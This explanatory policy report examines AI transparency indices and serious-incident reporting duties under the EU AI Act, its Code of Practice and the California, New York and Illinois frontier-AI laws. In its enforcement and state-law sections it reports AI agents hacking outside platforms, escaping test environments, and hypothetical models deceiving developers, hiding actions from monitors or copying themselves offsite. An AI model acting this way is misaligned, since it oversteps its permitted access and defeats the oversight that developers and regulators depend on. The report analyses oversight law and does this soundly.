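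Disclosure policies are easier to publish than usage statistics, because a company can write a policy once and leave it on its website, while statistics need regular work and may help competitors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that companies are most open with basic information for users and information the law already requires them to disclose, and least open about the consequences of use. But it attributes most of the differences to the companies' own choices, since firms facing similar pressures scored anywhere from 0% to 100%.

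Companies could also earn points by admitting that they lacked data. IBM told the Index team that it had no access to data on outside use of its Granite models, and it passed the indicator on the amount of usage. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google disclosed that it was processing more than 480 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a month and that the Gemini app had over 400 million monthly users. Google failed the same indicator because it didn't give one comparable figure for each of its channels.

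Some developers couldn't answer certain questions because another company held the data. After talking to companies, the researchers began giving such developers points for saying so and naming the company that holds the data, so that outsiders know whom to ask. This makes sense for a developer whose model runs on other companies' servers. It is a little generous to IBM, which owns and operates watsonx.ai and chose terms that keep it from seeing the data.

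Anthropic came third on usage data, behind Writer and IBM, with 3 of 5 points, mainly because of its Economic Index. On impact it earned only 2 of 7. It said that it couldn't share the usage of products built on Claude, and that it was unclear how this related to AI safety. The case of the biased recruitment software shows the connection, because investigators can't trace that kind of harm without knowing which products share a model.

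The indicators also miss some valuable disclosures. OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or emotional dependence were among the most informative figures any developer published in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* acknowledges that OpenAI discloses much more on this subject than Anthropic, and that no indicator covers it.

### What a score supports

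A point for monitoring is decent evidence that a company has published something specific. An outsider can read the scorers' reason for the point and check the policy. The point is much weaker evidence about how well the company finds and corrects faults, because good work earns no credit if the company keeps it secret.

Giving no credit for secret work is the right choice for this kind of index, because the researchers can't check private claims and companies would have an incentive to exaggerate. Embedded assessors can examine such work, but few companies have them so far. Pass-or-fail indicators could still better reflect the quality of monitoring. For example, researchers could check whether a developer publishes the error rates of its classifiers, the share of its traffic they cover, or the usual time between the first signal of a serious fault and its correction.

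Scores also varied with who wrote the report. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 out of 100 on the whole Index, and the six that didn't averaged 25. The gap was wider on monitoring, at 65% compared with 17%.

Some of this gap reflects which companies chose to take part. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs wrote their own reports and may be more open than the others. Without them, the other four companies that wrote reports still earned 50% of the monitoring points, three times the share of companies that didn't write one. Writing a report also lets a company publish new information. OpenAI could have described its practice on misuse in a few lines and might well have gained a sixth point.

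For the other six companies, the researchers could only score what they found. For each company, the human searchers missed relevant information on 8 to 17 indicators that the AI agent found, and the agent missed information on 4 to 16 that the humans found. The agent was especially useful for the indicators on use and effects, where information tends to be scattered across many pages. Because each search missed so much, there are probably some disclosures that neither found. All four companies that scored 0 for monitoring are among these six. xAI's zero therefore means that the team found no adequate public statement, though one may have existed. But every company, including xAI, had the chance to correct its scores, and a policy that two searches can't find is of little use to a researcher who needs to report an urgent flaw.

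Earlier editions had no monitoring group, so the scores can't show whether disclosure on monitoring is getting better or worse. The average for the whole Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the comparison is unreliable because the researchers made many indicators stricter and left only 9 of the 100 unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before.

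The project's page still lists the December 2025 edition as the latest. Its scores therefore predate the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI, and cover models that both companies have since replaced several times.

### Assessments with graded marks

A graded scale could avoid some of the odd results. The notes on bug bounties list four things to publish, so a scorer could give a quarter of a point for each. Anthropic might then have received some credit for a programme whose terms were secret. But someone would have to decide how much each part is worth, and companies can dispute a quarter of a point as easily as a whole one.

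*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic partial credit of 50% for its incident procedures because the plan is only partly finished. To give a mark like this, an assessor has to judge what a finished plan would look like.

The AI Safety Index relies even more on judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of independent experts to give developers letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. The experts can consider whether a safety practice is good, which the Transparency Index doesn't assess. In the Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ overall.

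The experts also have companies' answers to a survey in which the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers to link to their policies or explain why they kept them private. In one answer, Anthropic pointed to the section on post-deployment monitoring on its website and said it expected to publish more in the near future. Experts may well disagree about whether an answer like this deserves a little credit or none, and a reader who sees only the C+ can't tell what any of them thought of the company's monitoring. With the Transparency Index, the reader can look up which question Anthropic failed and why.

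*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) gives 16 companies a percentage score for each of eight promises they made to the Biden administration. Two of these promises relate to monitoring. The companies said they would encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and would share information about risks with governments and with each other.

OpenAI came first in the assessment of the White House promises with 83% overall, while the average was just over half. On the Transparency Index, it scored 35 out of 100 and came seventh of 13. Both assessments relied on public information, and some of the same researchers worked on both. The results differ largely because the assessments asked different questions. The White House promises dealt mainly with safety, about which OpenAI publishes a fair amount. A third of the Transparency Index concerns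 training data, computing power and other resources, about which OpenAI publishes almost nothing. A company's rank for "transparency" therefore depends heavily on what the assessors ask, and a ranking on monitoring alone would also look different.

The two assessments also overlap on one promise, to protect model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. A year later, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and it attributes the improvement partly to companies that published new information in response to the Index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a narrow question with a public answer plausibly pushed some companies to publish, because they knew exactly how to earn the point. The same approach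 could work for misuse policies and summaries of user feedback, which would take OpenAI and Anthropic very little effort to write.

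## Reporting serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with such a duty for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The EU's duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

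### Which models the duty covers

Article 55 applies only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the Act's definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is specific to these models' high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on things like public health, security or fundamental rights.

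In practice, the computing power used to train a model mostly determines whether its developer must report serious incidents under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. If a less capable model, not classified as having systemic risk, gives someone fatal medical advice, Article 55 does not require its developer to report the death.

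The developer of a covered model must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

### What counts as a serious incident

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

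- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss doesn't qualify as a serious incident, because the harm has to happen. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a pharmacist catches it, the developer doesn't have to report it. The AI Office might therefore learn about repeated mistakes of this kind only after one has injured a patient.

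**A slow harm to many users** is harder to classify. The definition provides no way to add up small harms, so a chatbot that made a million people slightly more dependent on it would probably never trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues' proposal to grade related incidents as a group would solve this, but it isn't in the Act. Discrimination is different because the item on fundamental rights doesn't contain the word "serious". Read literally, it could cover biased software unlawfully rejecting a single applicant, if someone discovered it.

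**Misuse by a third party** seems to be covered. The definition has no exception for it, and "indirectly" is broad enough to include a criminal who uses a model to shut down a hospital. Theft of information or a model's weights is less clearly covered if nobody has yet been hurt. Cybersecurity breaches aren't on the list, so a lawyer would have to argue that the theft was serious harm to property or breached someone's fundamental rights.

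### Monitoring under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies much of what the Act leaves open. It is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's part on systemic risk, with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting.

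Companies that sign the chapter agree to monitor a model from its release until they stop offering it. The chapter lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, bug bounties, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Signatories must consider the list, but no single method is compulsory. They must monitor the model in their own products, but the chapter has no matching rule for products other companies build, so a developer whose model runs on someone else's cloud doesn't have to obtain the logs.

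The rules on outside evaluators are stricter. A signatory must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are no more dangerous than ones already considered safe are exempt. The signatory may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain conditions, such as not disrupting the service, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, since "technical" retaliation would presumably include closing an account. But the signatory selects the evaluators, using criteria it publishes, and the rule doesn't protect researchers it turns down.

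To find serious incidents, signatories must also look at sources such as police reports, the press, social media and incident databases. They have to tell users and business customers how to report an incident to the company or the authorities.

### Deadlines and the content of a report

The chapter turns "without undue delay" into a number of days, which depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
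|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

California's main deadline, by comparison, is 15 days. The EU chapter allows later reports in exceptional circumstances. The cybersecurity row covers more than the Act's own definition and would have mattered in the 2025 espionage campaign. If Anthropic treated the intrusions as a serious breach, its initial report was due five days after it learned that Claude was involved. The public learned of the campaign about two months after the company first detected the activity.

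The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Suspecting that the model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm is enough, even without proof. Suppose a man dies on 1 March after taking a dose that a chatbot recommended. His family emails the developer on 10 March, and on 14 March staff find the conversation in the logs. The report is due on 24 March if the company became aware through the logs, or on 20 March if the email made it aware. The chapter doesn't define awareness, so a company that reads its email late could gain several days.

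The initial report covers seven things:

1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. which model was involved
5. what material shows the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or plans to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do.

The company can provide a root cause analysis later, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. It can also wait to report related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses, because both are harder to produce. If the company doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report.

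While the incident remains unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. In the example, the initial report was sent on 24 March, so updates would be due by 21 April and 19 May. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. If the company resolved it on 1 June, the deadline would be 31 July. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to reduce the related systemic risks. Tying the deadline to resolution makes sense for faults that take months to fix, but it leaves the final report with no fixed latest date. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

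On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a form for these reports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the form's fields follow the Code's list.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers incident reporting. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

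A company that hasn't signed the Code of Practice still has to obey Article 55 if its model has systemic risk. It must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. For incidents, it would need its own procedure for finding and reporting them, and a reason to think its deadlines meet the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". A non-signatory that allowed itself a month to report a death would have trouble defending that deadline when its competitors have accepted ten days. The Commission says that signing reduces the administrative burden and increases legal certainty.

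### High-risk systems: Articles 72 and 73

Separate duties fall on the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, such as recruitment software or AI in certain medical devices. In the biased CV screening case, the provider would be the company that built the recruitment product, even if it uses somebody else's model.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after it goes on sale. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they happened. The deadlines are 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that a provider can send an incomplete report to meet the deadline and complete it later. The provider must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later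 investigation of the cause.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July. The high-risk obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety law. Guides written before the change give the old date, as does the European Commission's announcement of its draft guidance on Article 73.

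Until December 2027, therefore, the recruitment company in the CV case has no duty under Article 73 to report the bias, even though it has the records that could reveal it. The model's developer may have a duty under Article 55, but it often can't see those records.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information from developers, evaluate their models and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. Models released before 2 August 2025 have a transition period until August 2027, but developers have already replaced many of them.

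At a press briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. A recall would be a real threat to a company that hosts its own model, but much less of one to a developer that has already published its weights.

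The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Companies whose models have systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

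The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced three ways to contact the AI Office: a complaint form, a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. Employees could use the whistleblower tool to reveal that their company had decided not to report an incident. The Code's drafters had asked for a whistleblower channel in 2025.

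Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies. That should help, although the drafters had called for the office's safety unit alone to grow to 100 people.

#### What OpenAI reported and what it didn't

OpenAI notified the AI Office when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It didn't file reports on two other incidents. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. In the other, independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim.

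Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no official report. Euractiv thinks OpenAI may be reading the duty to report rather narrowly. That seems right, but a narrow reading isn't necessarily wrong. If the agents tried to break in and failed, the event was a near miss, for which neither the Act nor the Code requires a separate report. Using a stranger's website to exchange messages is improper, but it is hard to call it serious harm to property. However, OpenAI made both judgements itself, and the facts of the RubyGems case are disputed.

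#### Whether the Act covers models in testing

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. In Anthropic's case, a model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' report that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Such a request gathers evidence and doesn't mean that the Commission has found a breach.

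The companies may have a strong defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption covers the tests. The defence would be strongest for OpenAI, because the main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model.

There is a decent argument on the other side. Article 55, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model. The Code's commitment on incidents covers a model's entire lifecycle, which the Code says includes development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, and a model that never reaches the market may not have a lifecycle in the Code's sense.

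*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That would be a serious gap in the Act, because a company whose servers an agent has broken into suffers the same damage whether or not the developer meant to sell the model.

### Vague causation, confidential reports and overlapping laws

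DLA Piper reports that industry has widely criticized the terms in the definition of a serious incident as vague or undefined. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* questions how anyone can uniformly apply the threshold for "serious", on which the whole procedure depends.

"Indirectly leads to" may be the hardest phrase to apply. Suppose a user dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot about loneliness. The developer can read the chatbot's replies in the logs, but can't tell from them whether the user would have lived if the replies had been different. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A developer that reported every user's suicide would therefore tell the AI Office very little about its model, while one that waited for proof that the chatbot contributed would report almost none.

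The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report serious incidents as an early warning system, which suggests reporting before the cause is certain. According to Taylor Wessing, the guidance also says that whether harm to property is serious depends on factors such as how permanent the damage is. A&O Shearman points out that the guidance doesn't cover reports under Article 55. Developers of general-purpose models can still learn from it, since the definition of a serious incident is the same under both articles.

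To deal with uncertainty, the Code accepts incomplete reports and states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with EU data protection law, where notifying the authorities of a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is unclear whether the principle will hold in practice. A company that expects its report to lead to an investigation has a reason to decide that a causal link was unlikely.

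Outsiders can't check such decisions, because the reports are confidential. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to deal with systemic risk, but it has no such rule for incident reports. Confidentiality protects information such as victims' medical details, but it also means that a competitor with the same fault may not hear about it. The public learned that OpenAI had filed nothing on RubyGems only because the Commission confirmed it to a journalist. The drafters responded that the AI Office should use what it learns from the reports in international discussions, while respecting trade secrets. That would help other governments more than it would help a deployer choosing a model.

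A single event can also require several reports. If an agent steals customers' personal data, the company responsible for the data may have 72 hours to tell a data protection authority, and cybersecurity law may require a further report. The draft guidance reduces this duplication for high-risk systems. Financial services, for instance, already have their own rules on reporting computer failures, so only incidents that involve fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions, would need an additional report under the AI Act. The Code has no comparable exemption for developers of general-purpose models, though it lets them redact information where other EU laws require this.

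## Incident reporting under US state laws

Congress has not passed a law that requires developers of foundation models to report incidents, so the duty comes from state law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have adopted most of its wording in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Who has to report in California

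AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the law California enacted on 29 September 2025. Under the law, a foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and only they can be fined for failing to report an incident.

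The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to fall under Article 55 but is outside SB 53. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could also stay below California's threshold. The state encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but doesn't require them to.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that defining frontier models too broadly burdens fairly harmless ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers. It doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which is arguably the bigger problem.

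### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The definition depends on another term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
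- carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A critical safety incident is any of the four events in this table:

| Event | Harm that must already have happened | Example that doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | Thieves copy the weights but haven't hurt anyone yet |
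| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm, presumably above the thresholds for a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack costs hospitals $200 million but injures nobody |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | An agent copies itself to outside servers, and staff delete the copies |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | A model does this in a test designed to provoke it |

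Three of the four therefore require harm. The law doesn't specify how much harm the second one requires, but it would presumably have to be catastrophic for a catastrophic risk to have become real.

The exclusion of stolen weights is the hardest to defend. Under SB 53, a developer can wait to report a theft until someone is injured, and by then nobody can recall the copies. A report is most useful in the first few days, when the police may still find the thieves and other developers can check whether the same group has attacked them. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must report a theft within days, whether or not it has injured anyone.

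The law also doesn't cover most of the harms described earlier. If a user dies after taking a dose that a chatbot recommended, the developer doesn't have to report the death to California, or even a hundred deaths like it, because the model was neither out of control nor doing any of the three things on the list. Biased recruitment software isn't reportable either. A repeat of the 2025 espionage campaign would probably be reportable only if Claude acted without meaningful human oversight and the campaign either caused more than $1 billion in damage or seriously injured more than 50 people.

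The fourth kind of incident is the only one in the law that gives real early warning. The model must deceive the developer, so deceiving a user or a deployer isn't enough. An agent that openly switches off a log because it slows down a task may not be deceiving anyone. The developer also has to judge whether the behaviour shows a "materially increased" risk, which it can do only if it was monitoring the model, so a company that doesn't monitor the agents its own staff use will rarely find anything to report.

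### Deadlines, contents and confidentiality

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. The law doesn't define discovery. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, written before the bill passed, describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. Under the enacted law, if a model deceives its developer on 1 March and staff discover this on 1 June, the report is due on 16 June.

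If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the risk. This rule doesn't fill the gaps in the table, because it applies only to events that already are critical safety incidents. Read literally, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to call the police when a terrorist group has stolen a model's weights and is about to use them for the first time, though any sensible company would do so.

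On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. So a developer could send Cal OES a few sentences and never explain the cause, whereas the EU's Code requires a final report.

Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The public will seldom know whether a model used more than 10^26 operations or deceived its developer, so these reports may be most useful as leads that Cal OES can ask a developer about.

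Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could matter more than the incident reports because they're due even when nothing has gone wrong, and they cover models that outsiders can't test.

The public can't obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries, because both are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security.

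From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report with anonymous totals. Only a few companies train models this large, so readers may be able to guess who reported what, and Cal OES may have to keep the report vague. A total of zero might mean only that the incidents that occurred didn't meet the definition.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of a year's sales. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be 600 times as much. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

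Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply with the law. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

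SB 53's whistleblower rules prohibit a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for disclosing a violation of the law, such as hiding a reportable incident, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these disclosures and update the employee every month on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

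A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. For these employment rules, SB 53 defines critical safety incidents slightly more broadly, so theft of model weights counts if it leads to a loss of property. The broader definition affects who is a covered employee, but not what the company must report.

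The protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The rules cover reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They do not mention journalists or outside assessors such as METR. This is a serious omission after the dismissals at OpenAI, because an employee who answers an assessor's questions frankly gets no clear protection from these rules.

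### New York's 72 hours

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed in 2026 replaced most of the act with text from California's law. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximum penalties as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, which are now $1 million and $3 million.

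In the Assembly's version of the amendment, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of incident as SB 53, word for word. Some guides are out of date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for instance, still gives New York's threshold for a catastrophe as 100 people instead of 50.

New York kept its shorter deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The text doesn't specify which 72-hour period applies if the two start at different times. The earlier one makes more sense, because otherwise a developer could delay its report by delaying its formal determination.

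Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may not publish anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The office can also make rules, and the law specifically allows it to consider asking for more information after an incident. That could make up for reports that are only a few sentences long, without a new law. However, the act has no whistleblower section and, unlike California's law, does not encourage reporting of incidents with smaller models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York Legislature's published code.

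### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It covers the same four kinds of incident. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which avoids the ambiguity in New York's law. The developer must tell the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Covered employees have protections similar to California's and may also take their concerns to the emergency management agency.

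The main new provision is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the public gets a redacted report.

As enacted, the Act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which covers safety frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in the next section, so the audit doesn't cover all of the Act's obligations, as Levi and colleagues say it does. An auditor would still see part of the incident process, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company must follow it. A good auditor could sample serious alerts that the company didn't report and ask why. The law doesn't clearly require that, although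 it would be the best check on incident reporting in any of the three states.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Trigger | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four | Same four |
| Starting point | Discovery | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
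| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the main report | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Publicity | Confidential reports, with yearly anonymous totals from 2027 | Same, from 2028 | Same, from 2029 |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

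The different starting points matter almost as much as the number of days. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an alert suggests that a model has been hiding its actions from its developer's monitors. By 9 a.m. on 3 March, staff have read enough transcripts to believe it. On 10 March a committee formally decides that this was a critical safety incident.

The Illinois report is due by 9 a.m. on 6 March. The New York report is due at the same time, or on 13 March if the deadline runs from the committee's formal decision. The California report is due on 18 March if the company discovered the incident when staff read the transcripts, and on 25 March if discovery means the formal decision. A company that operates in all three states will probably work to the Illinois deadline, so California may get faster reports without changing its own law. But a company could still send Illinois its report on 6 March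 and wait until 18 March to send the same report to Cal OES.

### How California is carrying the law out

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He also asked the group how companies or the state could shut down a dangerous model. In the same order, he told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

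On 18 November, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and to have the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input.

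The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Under the current definition, such an escape is reportable only if it injures someone, causes catastrophic harm, or involves certain kinds of deception. To receive routine reports of these events, the state would have to remove the injury requirement from at least the rules on stolen weights and loss of control. These are still only recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

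*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, is a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing laws like California's SB 53. It describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. The report lists how to sort information about AI incidents by urgency among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. It also recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

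Triage will be difficult if Cal OES gets a handful of short, technical reports from developers and thousands of complaints from the public. It would make more sense to ask first whether the danger is continuing and whether other developers' models might share the fault than to go by order of arrival or number of people harmed. Cal OES would often have to ask the developer, since the standard form doesn't cover either question. Reading everything in order of arrival would make the most important reports easy to miss. Sorting by the number of people harmed would give the lowest priority to a deceptive model that has hurt nobody, although it is the only early warning the law provides.

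Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at Cal OES, so the report's advice has a fair chance of influencing the office. Another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.

### The dispute over scope

John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, makes a similar case for SB 53. It supports disclosure and incident reports because they leave companies room to experiment and let lawmakers base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

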